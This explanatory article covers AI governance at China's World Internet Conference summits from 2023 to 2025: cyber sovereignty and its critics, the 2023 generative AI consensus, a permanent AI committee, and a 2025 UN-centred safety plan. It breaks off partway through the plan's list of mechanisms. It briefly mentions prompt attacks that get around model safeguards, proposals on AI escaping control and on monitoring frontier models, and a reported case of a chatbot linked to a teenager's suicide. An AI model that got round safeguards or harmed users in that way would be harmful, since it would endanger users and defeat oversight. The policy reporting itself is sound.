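# Artificial intelligence at the World Internet Conference's Wuzhen summits, 2023 to 2025

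## The World Internet Conference and its 2023 consensus on generative AI

The World Internet Conference (WIC) is a Beijing-based organisation that holds a yearly summit in Wuzhen, a canal town in Zhejiang province, eastern China. Officials, company executives and academics meet there to discuss how countries should build, use and regulate the internet. Artificial intelligence became a main subject in November 2023, a year after OpenAI released ChatGPT. At that summit, a WIC working group published a report and a ten-point "consensus" on generative AI (AI that produces text, images, sound, video or code). Most detailed accounts of what people said at Wuzhen come from WIC itself or from Chinese state media (China Daily, Global Times and the news agency Xinhua), and they record very little disagreement.

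### From a meeting to an organisation

The first summit ran from 19 to 21 November 2014 under Lu Wei, then China's top internet official. Silicon Republic's *China slides internet declaration under conference attendees' hotel room doors* reported that near the end of the summit, when many delegates had already left, the hosts slipped a nine-point draft declaration under hotel room doors at 11 pm and asked for any changes before 8 am the next day. The Register's *Culture CLASH* (2014) printed the text and noted that the meeting never adopted it.

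WIC became an international organisation on 12 July 2022. It had six founders, all Chinese except the first: the GSMA, the global trade association of mobile phone operators; CNCERT, China's national computer emergency response team; CNNIC, the centre that runs China's .cn domain; the companies Alibaba and Tencent; and Zhijiang Lab, a research institute in Zhejiang. "International" describes the membership and does not imply a treaty. The members are companies, associations, institutes and individuals, and the World Internet Conference (2024) counts 190 from around 40 countries. A General Assembly meets every five years, a Council takes charge between meetings, and a Secretariat does the daily work.

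The Chinese government is closely involved in the World Internet Conference (WIC). Zhuang Rongwen, director of the country's internet regulator, the Cyberspace Administration of China, took the top post in the new body, according to Li's *China's World Internet Conference goes 'international'* in the South China Morning Post. Huang Kunming, then head of the Communist Party's Publicity Department, spoke at the inaugural ceremony, according to Xinhua's *World Internet Conference Inaugural Ceremony Held in Beijing* (2022). Yang's *World Internet Conference and China's Promotion of Cyber Sovereignty* (2024) reports that the regulator and the Zhejiang government jointly host the summit and choose whom to invite. The party is also involved in the practical arrangements. In August 2023, WIC's secretary-general met Zhejiang's party publicity chief, who promised every effort on the preparations, according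 to the World Internet Conference's *WIC News* (2023).

WIC describes a summit as "1+4". The one is the programme of forums, and the four are a technology award ceremony, a presentation of "outstanding cases" of cooperation online, a trade fair called the Light of Internet Expo, and a competition called "Straight to Wuzhen". Nearly everything of interest about AI happens in the forums. China Daily (2023) reports that the 2023 summit had twenty themed sub-forums in addition to the opening ceremony and a plenary session.

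### Cyber sovereignty and its critics

Two phrases have been associated with the summit since President Xi Jinping opened the second one in December 2015. One is "cyber sovereignty", the claim that a state's authority over its territory extends to the internet there. Xi (2015), in *Remarks by H.E. Xi Jinping President of the People's Republic of China*, derived it from the principle of sovereign equality in the UN Charter, arguing that each country should choose its own way of developing and regulating the internet without interference from others. Wuhan University, the Shanghai Academy of Social Sciences and the China Institute of Contemporary International Relations later developed this into a definition, which WIC publishes. Their *Sovereignty in Cyberspace* (2020) says a state enjoys "supremacy and independence" over the infrastructure, organisations, behaviour and data inside its borders.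 The state has rights to legislate, administer, judge and defend itself there, and duties such as keeping out of other countries' critical networks.

The other phrase, "a community with a shared future in cyberspace", is vaguer. China Daily's *Jointly Build a Community with a Shared Future in Cyberspace* (2019) calls it the conference's permanent theme. Yang observes that Chinese foreign policy concepts often start as slogans and are defined later. The definition of this one comes from Xi's 2015 speech, which listed four principles (cyber sovereignty, peace and security, openness and cooperation, good order) and five proposals, ranging from building infrastructure to a system of internet governance in which no single party makes the decisions. Endorsing the community therefore includes endorsing cyber sovereignty, the first of the four principles.

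Critics say that the conference exists to make state control of the internet respectable. Before the first summit, Amnesty International's *Internet freedom faces new attack* (2014) warned that China wanted to make its domestic rules a model for the world, citing blocked websites and people imprisoned for their posts. *The Contestation and Shaping of Cyber Norms Through China's Internet Sovereignty Agenda* (McKune and Ahmed, 2018) describes the agenda's domestic goal as absolute control over the population's digital experience, and lists the creation of WIC among the ways of promoting the agenda. When WIC became an organisation, David Bandurski predicted in China Media Project's *Taking China's Global Cyber Body to Task* (2022) that the regulator would run the secretariat from within and that foreign members would be tokens. Konstantinos Komaitis, an internet policy specialist, wrote in Brookings'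 *Protecting the open internet from China's latest governance body* that civil society is "neither invited nor welcome", although the heads of Apple and Google have attended.

Xi replied in 2015 that freedom needs order, and that users have a right to express themselves within the law. The three institutions go further and deny that sovereignty means "sealing off the cyberspace or breaking it up"; they also leave a role for companies and other non-state bodies. This answers the charge that cyber sovereignty would split the internet into national pieces, but it hardly addresses the charge of censorship. The same paper lists restricting information that "undermines social interests" among the ordinary activities of a state, and critics worry about who decides which information does that. The paper also endorses the free flow of information only "on the basis of proper order".

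It is harder to say whether the summit has persuaded anyone. Yang finds that the major Western governments have in effect boycotted it, while most regular government attendees belong to the Non-Aligned Movement, the group of states that stayed out of both Cold War blocs. In 2018, 119 countries voted for a UN working group on state conduct online, a step she reads as favourable to China's approach, and 52 of them were frequent guests at Wuzhen. But those governments may well have held such views before they attended, and Yang did not set out to measure the summit's influence.

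### The Global AI Governance Initiative

Xi announced the Global AI Governance Initiative at the Belt and Road Forum in Beijing on 18 October 2023, so delegates had a new Chinese text to discuss when they met in Wuzhen that November. *Foreign Ministry Spokesperson's Remarks on the Global AI Governance Initiative* (China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, 2023) confirms the announcement. China sent the initiative to the UN Secretary-General with the *Letter dated 23 October 2023 from the Permanent Representative of China* (United Nations, 2023).

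The full text, China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Global AI Governance Initiative* (2023), consists of a preamble and eleven proposals. Many of the proposals could appear in any government's AI principles. They cover privacy, non-discrimination, ethics review, testing based on risk, and research that keeps AI "under human control". The Chinese government also wants countries to stop terrorists and organised criminals from misusing AI, and major powers to be prudent about military uses.

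The Initiative also applies cyber sovereignty to AI. It says that companies supplying AI abroad should respect the sovereignty and obey the laws of the countries they sell to, and that nobody should use AI to manipulate public opinion or interfere in another country's "social systems". China also objects to "exclusive groups" that keep others from developing AI, and to "unilateral coercive measures" that disrupt the supply chain. The text names no country, but the description fits American restrictions on selling advanced chips to China. The Initiative promises developing countries assistance and a greater voice. It also suggests that UN members discuss an international institution to govern AI, but doesn't specify what powers the institution would have.

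### The AI sessions of November 2023

The summit of 8 to 10 November had several sessions on AI. WIC released its report on generative AI on the second day, at a sub-forum called "AI empowering industrial development". Executives of Baidu, Alibaba and the retailer JD spoke in another session. The Flanders-China Chamber of Commerce's *Generative AI in the spotlight at 2023 World Internet Conference* (2023), a digest of press reports, mentions a breakout session on the inherent risks of AI and notes that few delegates came from Western countries.

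When the executives discussed large models, the usual Chinese term for big general-purpose systems such as those behind ChatGPT, they talked mostly about business. *Specialists offer peek at the future of AI* (Cheng and Ma, 2023) gives the fullest account. Wu Yongming, Alibaba's chief executive, said that about half of China's large models ran on his company's cloud and that Alibaba would soon open-source a model with 72 billion parameters. Robin Li of Baidu said that models create no value by themselves, and that entrepreneurs still buying chips to build their own from scratch were heading the wrong way and could waste a great deal of society's resources. Baidu already had a model that those entrepreneurs could use. Guo Kaitian of Tencent reported more than 50 large-model products for ten industries and promised AI that would be "knowable, controllable, available and reliable".

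In *Industry experts call for AI governance, cooperation* (2023), a press report reposted by Tsinghua University, Yang Yuanqing, chairman of the computer maker Lenovo, said that large language models would accelerate the wide use of AI and that privacy and data security problems remained to be solved. In the same report, Ji Weidong, a legal scholar at Shanghai Jiao Tong University, warned that a language model in conversation can retrieve more personal information than a search engine does. Zhou Hongyi, founder of 360, a company that sells security products, wanted security at the centre of AI governance. Zeng Yi of the Chinese Academy of Sciences told the audience that AI is never neutral, because its training data already contain society's biases and it is likely to amplify them.

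Some summaries of the summit also quote Kai-Fu Lee, the investor behind the start-up 01.AI (Lingyi Wanwu in Chinese), as saying that his team could compete with OpenAI and Google. He said this when his company launched its first model, Yi-34B. Global Times' *Companies rush to launch LLMs amid global AI frenzy* (2023) reported the remark on 7 November, the day before the summit opened, so the remark is not evidence that he spoke at Wuzhen.

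The reported comments on the Global AI Governance Initiative were all friendly. Luigi Gambardella, who heads a business association called ChinaEU, told Ma and Ma (2023), in *China major force in responsible AI use, experts say*, that it answered countries opposed to "unilateral coercive measures" and that its risk levels matched Europe's approach to regulation. Tomas Lamanauskas, deputy head of the International Telecommunication Union (ITU), the UN agency for telecommunications, was less enthusiastic. He said that the Initiative mirrored China's progress in digital transformation, then spoke about the need to keep AI from widening the gap between rich and poor countries. Wu Shenkuo of the Internet Society of China urged everyone to put the Initiative into practice, though in the reported comments none of the three said what that would involve.

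### The report and its ten points

The World Internet Conference's working group on AI, which had nearly 40 members, first met on 30 August 2023 and published its *Developing Responsible Generative Artificial Intelligence Research Report and Consensus* (2023) ten weeks later, on 9 November. The list of contributors covers 44 organisations, about thirty of them Chinese. It includes most of the leading Chinese developers, including Baidu, Alibaba Cloud, Tencent, Huawei, SenseTime, iFlytek and Zhipu. The foreign contributors are mostly Cisco, the Chinese subsidiaries of IBM and Intel, a few European academics and consultants, and people from standards bodies such as the ITU and the British Standards Institution. OpenAI, Google and Anthropic are not listed. All seven editors worked at the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology, a government research institute. Global Times'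 *China releases research paper on developing responsible generative AI* (2023) presented the report as "a fresh effort from China" rather than an international one.

The chapter on risks has three parts. The technical part covers biased training data, leaks of private data (Samsung reported three within 20 days of starting to use ChatGPT), false output, cyberattacks, and "model collapse", which occurs when developers train new models on the output of old ones. It also covers dependence on a few underlying models, whose flaws would spread to all the products built on them if thousands of products rest on so few. In the part on human-machine relations, the working group worries that people will stop thinking for themselves or become emotionally attached to chatbots, and that chatbots may have driven someone to suicide. The last part, on society, covers lost jobs, carbon emissions, copyright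 and inequality between languages. Arabic, for example, has over 420 million speakers but far too few software tools.

The consensus then sets out ten points. In brief, the working group asks for:

1. a people-centred approach that balances development with safety;
2. economic, social and environmental sustainability;
3. suitable laws and policies, a review of intellectual property law, and international standards;
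4. shared computing power and data, secure open-source release, and training for workers and the public;
5. safe and reliable systems under control throughout their life cycle;
6. transparency and explainability;
7. better data governance and protection of privacy;
8. diverse training data and fair, affordable access;
9. clear accountability and traceable results;
10. systems that follow human intentions and ethics.

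Three of the consensus's first four points are about growing the industry and spreading its benefits, and safety is fifth.

Points 5, 9 and 10 are the most relevant to safety, and some are more specific than others. In point 5, the working group wants developers to defend models against prompt attacks, in which a user words a request to get around a model's safeguards. It also wants people to know when they are dealing with an AI, and systems to be "supervised and controlled by humans in a timely manner". The text does not specify who should supervise, how soon counts as "timely", or what a supervisor must be able to do, such as stop the system, so a company could claim that almost any arrangement complies.

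In Point 9, the working group wants accountability at every stage from design to deployment, with somebody liable when harm occurs. It does not address the hard question of how to divide liability between the firm that trained a model, the firm that built a product on it and the person who used it. Its one sentence on tracing, "Ensure GenAI results are traceable", appears next to a recommendation for ethics committees and gives no method. The most concrete proposal in the point is a regulatory sandbox, where firms can try out products under relaxed rules, which helps innovators more than it restrains them.

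Point 10 comes closest to technical advice. Its aim is value alignment, which means getting a model to act on human intentions and values. The working group calls for research on theory and tools and for better human ability to "design, understand and supervise" models. It lists several methods: better training data, manual or automated detection, red team testing (deliberate attempts to make a model misbehave), watermarking and content filtering. These methods are not equally relevant to alignment. Red team testing reveals how a model behaves under pressure, but a watermark only shows that a machine made the content, and a filter catches bad output without changing the model that produced it. The working group also does not specify whose values count, an awkward gap in a document meant for every political system.

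The working group does not discuss catastrophic risks, such as AI helping someone make a weapon of mass destruction or escaping human control on a large scale, in either the risk chapter or the ten points. The phrase "loss of control" refers to software developers who build on a model they do not fully understand, and a remark that people might fall under the "sway" of machines concerns the division of labour. Artificial general intelligence appears only as a promising trend. The group's survey of other work mentions OpenAI's Superalignment team, which OpenAI had set up to control systems much smarter than humans, but describes its task simply as aligning AI with human values. The survey also includes one sentence on the Bletchley Declaration, which China had signed a week earlier. The group therefore knew about the subject. The text does not explain the omission, which may reflect the speed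 of the drafting or the interests of a group made up largely of companies with products to sell.

The consensus was not binding. The World Internet Conference (2023) called the report "an important outcome" of the summit, but the consensus has no signatories, deadlines, reporting duties or penalties, and the contributors made no pledge to apply it in their own firms. Chinese companies were already bound by the government's interim measures on generative AI services of August 2023. Efforts to put the consensus into practice were still under way a year later. The Internet Governance Forum's *IGF 2024 WS 105 Developing Tools for Responsible Application of Gen AI* (2024) is a proposal for a workshop at the UN's open yearly meeting on internet policy, with the stated purpose of promoting the "effective implementation" of the consensus. By then WIC was replacing the working group with a permanent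 AI committee.

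## The 2024 summit: a permanent AI committee and help for developing countries

The summit of 19 to 22 November 2024 was titled "Embracing a People-Centered and AI-for-Good Digital Future". It also produced new bodies that WIC meant to last. CGTN's *2024 WIC Wuzhen Summit concludes, new initiatives highlighted* (2024), a report by China's state broadcaster, lists four new initiatives: an award for services to the internet, a permanent AI committee, a training academy and a cooperation programme for think tanks. Guests from over 130 countries and regions took part, some of them online.

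### Speakers and sessions

Xi Jinping sent a video message to the opening ceremony on 20 November. He called for innovative, safe and inclusive growth in cyberspace, according to Global Times' *Innovative, safe and inclusive growth in cyberspace urged as WIC opens* (2024), but the passages it reported do not mention AI. Zeng Yi, who had spoken at Wuzhen the year before, told the newspaper that Xi's remarks were about technologies such as AI, and that the "bottom line of safety" had to hold. Vice Premier Ding Xuexiang attended in person and spoke about the digital divide and cybersecurity. The World Intellectual Property Organization (WIPO), a UN agency, supported the summit. The foreign politicians named in WIPO's *Embracing a People-Centered and AI-for-Good Digital Future* (2024) were the vice-presidents of Honduras and Zambia and a deputy prime minister of Vietnam, and no Western government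 had a speaker at the opening.

Li Junhua, the UN under-secretary-general for economic and social affairs, also spoke by video. In his message, which appears in full in the United Nations' *2024 World Internet Conference Wuzhen Summit* (2024), he called for a people-centred approach to AI and reminded delegates of the Global Digital Compact, which UN members had adopted in September. He invited them to the UN's Internet Governance Forum in Riyadh that December and said Wuzhen's results would be "valuable inputs" there. Li was friendly, but he treated Wuzhen as one contributor to the UN's own process and did not mention the new committee.

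Of the summit's 24 sub-forums, the closest to AI safety was the Forum on Responsible Development and Application of AI on 21 November, which WIPO hosted with People's Daily Online, the Cyber Security Association of China and the security company DAS-Security. Liu Hua, who runs WIPO's office in China, talked mainly about intellectual property: whether an AI system can be an inventor, and why countries disagree over copyright in what AI produces. Teo Nie Ching, Malaysia's deputy communications minister, raised the most concrete harm. According to the Hangzhou government's *Forum calls for responsible development and application of AI* (2024), she described an American mother's accusation that a chatbot company had caused the death of her 14-year-old son, who killed himself after becoming obsessed with a chatbot. Zhang Weimin, an engineer at the Cyberspace Administration of China, asked for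 more social responsibility and an end to improper use.

Company executives again talked mostly about business. *Wuzhen Summit*, a South China Morning Post article (Jiang and Cao, 2024), quotes Alibaba's Wu Yongming as saying that AI was becoming a "superintelligent body". He meant that it would raise productivity in every industry and did not present this as a danger. Eric Jing of the payments company Ant Group said humans must take responsibility for managing the risks.

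### The AI committee

WIC's secretary-general, Ren Xianliang, had announced the Specialized Committee on Artificial Intelligence in October, and it first met in Wuzhen on 20 November. The World Internet Conference (2024) calls it the organisation's first specialised, permanent branch. It began with over 170 members, who elected Wang Jian, the founder of Alibaba Cloud and president of Zhijiang Lab, as chief chairman. The other chairs are:

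- Wendy Hall, a computer scientist at the University of Southampton;
- Schahram Dustdar of TU Wien in Austria;
- Zhang Yaqin of Tsinghua University;
- Zeng Yi, who directs the Beijing Institute of AI Safety and Governance;
- Zhou Hongyi, the founder of 360.

Below them are 24 vice-chairs and eight advisers.

Jiang and Cao call the same body the "AI Experts Committee" and Wang Jian its "chief expert". They say it has about 170 members, including Hall, Dustdar and Zhang, and was announced at the same summit. Trivium China's *WIC inaugurates "Artificial Intelligence Professional Committee"* (2024), a note by a research firm, uses another name, so the variation probably comes from translation.

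The two accounts differ more over whom the committee serves. Citing a statement by the Cyberspace Administration of China, Jiang and Cao say that the committee will help promote China's perspective on how to govern AI, while WIC describes it as an international platform. The membership is international to a degree (the regulator said that the American chipmaker AMD and other US businesses had delegates), but four of the six chairs work in China. WIC's council confirms additions to the committee's leadership, and the regulator's director, Zhuang Rongwen, chaired the November 2025 session that confirmed some (World Internet Conference, 2025). The Post is not disinterested either, since Alibaba owns it.

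By November 2025 the committee had over 190 members and three programmes, according to the World Internet Conference (2025). Wei Kai of the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology, whose staff edited the 2023 report, leads the Standards Program with John Higgins, a former head of the European industry association DigitalEurope. Sun Maosong of Tsinghua leads the Industry Program. In 2025 the Standards Program held seminars on the state of international AI standards, and the Industry Program held symposiums on AI in science and health care (World Internet Conference, 2025).

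Zeng Yi and Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who both have a record in the field, lead the AI Safety and Governance Program. Ó hÉigeartaigh is at the University of Cambridge and was the founding executive director of its Centre for the Study of Existential Risk. The World Internet Conference's *Leads of AI Safety and Governance Promotion Program* (2025) lists 24 member organisations. Most are Chinese, including Alibaba, Tencent, the country's three big telecoms operators and two state media companies. The few from abroad include the Arab ICT Organization, the Cloud Security Alliance and Sri Lanka's computer emergency team. The program also has twelve invited experts, some from Germany and Brazil. Its one observer is the Chinese model developer MiniMax, and no Western developer of frontier models takes part.

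WIC credits the three programmes with more than ten meetings and three research outputs in 2025. One meeting was a workshop in Geneva in July, during the International Telecommunication Union's AI for Good summit, where Hall, Zeng and Ó hÉigeartaigh all spoke. The World Internet Conference (2025) account gives general recommendations: laws that keep pace with technology, better methods for detecting bias, and more training in emerging economies. The safety programme took up a narrower subject on 20 March 2026, when it gathered more than 50 experts for a symposium on "Frontier AI Development and Its Safety Risks". They discussed the outline of a report on those risks, according to World Internet Conference (2026). The committee works through symposiums, publications and initiatives, none of which binds member companies.

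### The Research Report on Global AI Governance

The other substantial AI text of 2024 was the Shanghai Academy of Social Sciences' *Research Report on Global AI Governance*, which WIC publishes. Fifteen Chinese universities and institutes wrote it, and no foreign institution contributed. The fifteen include Fudan, Tongji and Wuhan universities and the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology.

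The institutes identify ten issues: national sovereignty, social change and sustainable development, innovation and industry, human-machine emotions and bioethics, false or manipulative content, the security of models and algorithms, data and privacy, product liability, intellectual property, and the AI divide, which is the gap between countries in computing power, data, skills and influence over the rules. The institutes go further than the 2023 consensus on liability by distinguishing the designer or operator of a product from its manufacturer and its user, but they do not propose how much liability each should bear.

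The institutes repeat the Global AI Governance Initiative's complaint about access to technology, but in sharper language, criticizing "geopolitical games" and "technological blockades". They also mention the American export controls on advanced chips, which the Initiative does not.

They then set out three principles, all close to the Initiative's. The first is respect for national sovereignty. The second is a balance between development and security, with safety measures from research to use. The third is equality, mutual benefit and inclusiveness, which covers equal rights to develop AI, sharing knowledge and preventing monopolies.

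The institutes also want an international governance body for AI under the UN, which would "coordinate major issues" of development, security and governance. They do not specify its powers, and neither does the Initiative. They give WIC a "crucial" role alongside the International Organization for Standardization and the World Economic Forum. More practically, they suggest that major powers set up emergency liaison mechanisms for AI. The report excludes military AI on the ground that it belongs to a separate international process.

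The most severe risks get two brief mentions. Under bioethics, the institutes call for ethics rules to "prevent AI from losing control or harming human life". They also list dangers in chemistry, biology and nuclear energy among the constraints on development, alongside AI's energy use and possible job losses. This is slightly more than the 2023 working group said, but the chapter on action names neither risk. Zeng Yi had already gone much further at a WIC seminar that September, before the summit. In *Promoting Global AI Safety and Governance Capacity-building through International Cooperation*, published by the International Research Center for AI Ethics and Governance, he said that no country's AI could ensure absolute safety, and that countries should prepare together for "potential catastrophic or existential risks" from advanced systems.

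### China's resolution and action plan at the UN

Nii Narku Quaynor, a Ghanaian internet pioneer, said that Africa needs skills and education, affordable equipment and infrastructure, and electricity to develop AI and not only use it. China had made the same broad subject, known as capacity building, its main theme at the UN that year. Capacity building covers training, technology, money and advice that help a country develop, use and regulate AI.

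On 1 July 2024 the General Assembly adopted a Chinese resolution on AI capacity-building without a vote. Foreign minister Wang (2024) counted 143 co-sponsors in *Promoting Development for All and Bridging the AI Divide*. The United States supported the resolution, just as China had supported an American one on safe and trustworthy AI in March, according to Geopolitechs' *Chinese Foreign Minister at UN*. Agreement was easy partly because the text doesn't require anyone to pay for anything. In the UN General Assembly's *Enhancing international cooperation on capacity-building of artificial intelligence* (2024), member states "encourage" one another to offer training, joint laboratories and technical assistance, with technology transfers only "on mutually agreed terms". They also asked the Secretary-General to report on the difficulties of developing countries and, like the fifteen institutes,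 left out military AI.

China followed with an action plan on 25 September, at a meeting it hosted with Zambia in New York. The plan has five goals (infrastructure, uses in industry, literacy and training, data, and safety) and ten actions. Most of the actions begin with "China is ready to" and have no budget or date. The exception is a promise to hold ten workshops, mainly for developing countries, by the end of 2025. Participants from nearly 40 countries had already attended a first workshop in Shanghai. On safety, China offered to share its methods for testing, evaluating and certifying AI.

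The plan does not name WIC. Ren Xianliang linked the two in April 2026, when he renamed WIC's training academy and presented the change as a response to the UN resolution (World Internet Conference, 2026).

### The academy and its courses

WIC launched the Digital Academy at the 2024 summit and began its first course the next day. Forty senior people from governments, companies and social organisations in 32 developing countries spent three days in Wuzhen, according to the World Internet Conference (2024). Two of the six lectures it describes were on AI. Zhou Hongyi spoke about large language models, and Alexandra Brintrup of Cambridge spoke about AI in manufacturing. The other lectures covered the digital economy, trade rules, online commerce and Europe's experience. Participants also watched drones and tried autonomous driving.

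The courses of 2025 varied in how much they had to do with AI:

- In April, officials and company staff from across Asia took a cybersecurity course. It covered frameworks for AI safety governance and simulations of AI-powered attack and defence, the World Internet Conference (2025) reports, without giving a headcount.
- In July, people from 26 countries and regions studied data rules and digital trade. The academy ran this course with a unit of China's internet regulator, according to the World Internet Conference (2025).
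- In November, over 40 people from more than 30 countries and regions came to Wuzhen, as CRI Online (2025), the website of China's state radio, reported. Tan (2025), a Singaporean who has lectured for the academy, lists Costa Rica, Tajikistan, Sierra Leone, Brazil and the Netherlands among their homes, and AI governance among their subjects.

The fullest treatment of AI came in Hong Kong from 12 to 14 April 2026. Nearly 40 people attended from 16 countries and regions, including mainland China, Hong Kong, Myanmar, Cambodia, Uruguay, Burundi, Ethiopia and Zimbabwe. According to the World Internet Conference's summary of the three lectures, Higgins spoke about standards and the fragmented state of AI regulation. Zhu Xiaodong of DAS-Security covered drones and AI agents, programs that carry out tasks on their own, and warned that agents are gaining wider permissions, which gives attackers more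 ways in. Robert Wang of the social media company Weibo recommended monitoring that blocks abnormal behaviour, and testing systems in an internal sandbox first. This material is useful for officials who have to buy or regulate such systems, though three days is a short time to cover it.

In July 2026 the World Internet Conference (2026) put its training total at more than 500 professionals from dozens of countries. The two Wuzhen courses and the Hong Kong one account for only about 120. CRI Online's *WIC Digital & AI Academy Advances Its Mission* (2026) counts more than ten programmes since 2024, which makes the total plausible, but many of those people will have studied subjects other than AI, since Tan's list of courses includes online commerce and the digital preservation of cultural heritage. Some activities are also less substantial than a course. In June 2026, 35 trade officials from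 30 countries met Ren in Beijing and toured a technology park, but the International Trade Centre, a joint agency of the UN and the World Trade Organization, ran their training (World Internet Conference, 2026).

Independent accounts are scarce. Lingua Sinica's *China Internet Body Holds Global Training* (2025) notes that the organisers of the July 2025 course did not disclose which countries took part, and describes WIC as a promoter of Beijing's vision of internet governance. Some of the academy's publicity fits that description. CRI Online wrote that trainees viewed China as a "mirror" for their own development, and quoted a Sri Lankan official who concluded that electronic payments "can serve as a tool for social governance". But the trainees also asked for more topics and cases from developing countries, according to the World Internet Conference (2025), which passed the request on to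 the academy's partners, including Alibaba, Tencent, SAP and Kaspersky.

The courses address the first of Quaynor's three needs, but they do not provide equipment or electricity. The committee did not propose ways to finance AI in poorer countries until its 2025 report.

The Think Tank Cooperation Program has less to offer developing countries. Its 60 founding think tanks all come from Europe and Asia (World Internet Conference, 2024), so Africa and Latin America had no part in it at the start. In its first full year, the programme produced 13 reports and a joint study on digital infrastructure and the digital divide, and organised a visit to Germany (World Internet Conference, 2025).

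Two later items had only been announced when WIC and the Chinese press described them. One was a course on AI-driven digital trade in Xi'an in July 2026, for which the World Internet Conference (2026) reported applications from Russia, India, Pakistan, Ethiopia and Sierra Leone. The other was a set of 18 proposals for "global open artificial intelligence", which Science and Technology Daily's *2026 Wuzhen Summit Concluded, Key Outcomes Released* (2026) lists among the main results of the November 2026 summit. Ren had told the trade officials in June that open-source technology would let developing countries leapfrog. A free model saves them the cost of training one, but they still need computers and power to run it.

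## The 2025 summit: frontier models and a plan for a UN-centred safety system

The summit of 6 to 9 November 2025 produced the most ambitious text on AI safety of the three summits. The AI committee's safety programme published this plan of about 40 pages for a global system under the United Nations, with emergency measures to stop dangerous research. China Daily's *Wuzhen Summit draws global spotlight on AI, digital cooperation* (2025) reports over 1,600 participants from more than 130 countries and regions. The 24 sub-forums covered five areas, including AI, and companies showed more than 40 large models at the expo.

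### The Frontier AI Models Forum and the six-company dialogue

A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose models of its time. Safety researchers often use the term when they discuss extreme dangers, such as AI that helps someone build a weapon. The Frontier AI Models Forum of 8 November was mostly about cybersecurity and industrial growth. WIC organised it with the security company 360 Group on the theme that strong security helps the AI model industry grow, and more than 100 people attended, according to China Daily's *Healthy development of frontier AI models explored in Wuzhen* (2025). 360 Group had a commercial interest in that theme. Two days before the forum, the AI committee had appointed a representative of the company as a vice-chair, WIC reported.

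Wu Dong, chief engineer of the Cyberspace Administration of China, said China would keep prioritising AI in its five-year plan for 2026 to 2030, especially basic research, open-source ecosystems and industrial clusters. *AI future depends as much on responsible governance as technology, experts say* (Li, 2025) also quotes Lu Wei of the Cyber Security Association of China, who shares a name with the official who ran the first summit. He called AI security "the lifeline of development" and said it safeguards innovation rather than constraining it. Hu Zhenquan, who runs 360's digital security business, recommended using AI to protect AI systems. Hou Shengli of Cisco wanted checks throughout a system's life, from finding vulnerabilities to protecting data.

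Gerald Vernez, a former Swiss cyber defence representative, told countries to settle their strategy before choosing technology and to strengthen "digital sovereignty built on trust, resilience and cooperation". WIC uses similar language, but Vernez meant resilience and, in the reported remarks, did not mention a state's right to control content. In *Scholar calls for a collaborative and secure AI future in Wuzhen*, the journalist Zheng Zhuling (2025) reports that Zheng Shuiquan of Renmin University was confident that openness, cooperation and joint governance of risks would make AI safe and inclusive. None of the reported speakers discussed how to test a frontier model for dangerous abilities or when a developer should withhold one.

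The bluntest warning came from one of six Hangzhou companies that shared a stage. Known in China as the "six little dragons", they were the model developer DeepSeek, the robot makers Unitree and DEEP Robotics, BrainCo (brain-computer interfaces), ManyCore Tech (spatial intelligence) and the games studio Game Science. DeepSeek, which had skipped China's major technology conferences since its low-cost model made headlines around the world in January 2025, sent Chen Deli, a senior researcher.

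Chen expected AI to help people greatly in the short term. Within five to ten years, he said, it could become good enough to take over some jobs and put people out of work. Within ten to twenty years it could take over the rest of the work people do, and technology companies would then have to act as society's "defender". RTHK's *DeepSeek rep warns of huge job losses as AI improves* (2025), a Reuters report, quotes him as "extremely positive about the technology" but negative about its possible effect on society. DIGITIMES's *As AI advances, DeepSeek calls for moral accountability* adds a demand that companies openly disclose which professions are likely to disappear.

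In the reported remarks, Chen offered no data for his dates and did not explain what a "defender" would do beyond disclosure. His warning still stands out because company speakers at the two earlier summits had talked mostly about business. In *DeepSeek Is Warning of a Jobpocalypse*, the Bloomberg columnist Thorbecke (2025) thought it worth hearing partly because Beijing "has spent years trying to bury" the topic. The safety plan published at the same summit covers jobs only briefly, mentioning "employment structure adjustments" once in a list of economic risks.

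On 9 November John Higgins presented a report on international AI standards, according to China Daily (2025). A preview in China Daily (2025) lists the uneven participation of developing countries among the problems the report covers. WIC's academy also ran its November course for officials and managers, mainly from developing countries. The course focused on the digital economy and sustainable development, according to the World Internet Conference (2025), so AI was only part of it.

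### Who wrote the plan

The plan's title begins *Advancing a Global Framework for AI Safety and Governance* and gives human well-being as the purpose. Zeng Yi and Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, the safety programme's two leads, presented the plan on 8 November, according to China Daily (2025). Zeng, Wang and colleagues wrote it. Apart from two WIC staff members, they all came from Chinese research bodies, chiefly Zeng's Beijing institute and the Chinese Academy of Sciences and its university.

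A longer list of experts and contributors includes Wendy Hall, the philosopher Vincent Müller, Anna Abramova of the Moscow State Institute of International Relations, and staff of Alibaba Cloud, Tencent and MiniMax. OpenAI, Google and Anthropic do not appear on it. The people listed supplied "contents or comments", so they may not all agree with every proposal.

The drafting took at least five months. China Daily (2025) reports that at a seminar in June, more than 20 experts advised the group to match the response to the size of the risk and to connect the framework to the UN's Sustainable Development Goals. The final text includes the first suggestion, but it mentions sustainable development only in general terms, without connecting the framework to the Goals.

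### Five borrowed models and 25 mechanisms

Zeng and colleagues start from institutions that already manage dangers across borders.

| Field | Institution | What the authors want to borrow |
|---|---|---|
| Nuclear safety | International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) | Inspections combined with technical help, and early notice of accidents |
| Climate | Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) | Regular scientific assessments that inform policy |
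| Trade | World Trade Organization (WTO) | Clear rules and binding settlement of disputes |
| Health | World Health Organization (WHO) | Reporting of outbreaks and a fast joint response |
| Aviation and shipping | International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO) and International Maritime Organization | Common technical standards, audits and accident investigation |

They accept that AI governance "cannot simply replicate existing institutional models", because AI spreads across more fields and changes faster. They are less frank about those institutions' weaknesses. They praise the WTO's system as efficient, for instance, but its appeals body stopped hearing cases in December 2019, after the United States had blocked the appointment of new judges. The IAEA's inspectors can count fuel rods and measure uranium. An AI inspectorate would need a different method, because a trained model is a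 file that somebody can copy in minutes, but the authors don't propose one.

The plan identifies four problems, and the 25 mechanisms in its appendix follow the same order:

- **Preparing for dangers that nobody can predict well.** The ten mechanisms are a network to track technology and give early warning, regular updating and mutual recognition of rules, shared testing tools, a common classification of risks, ways to trace AI-generated content, joint law enforcement, talks on AI escaping control, monitoring of frontier models, governance of critical resources, and emergency intervention.
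- **Differences in wealth, institutions and priorities between countries.** The nine mechanisms are open consultation, practical cooperation, transparent decision-making, technology transfer, new kinds of finance, long-term capacity building, public assessment of each country's participation, hearings on major decisions, and duties that vary with a country's means.
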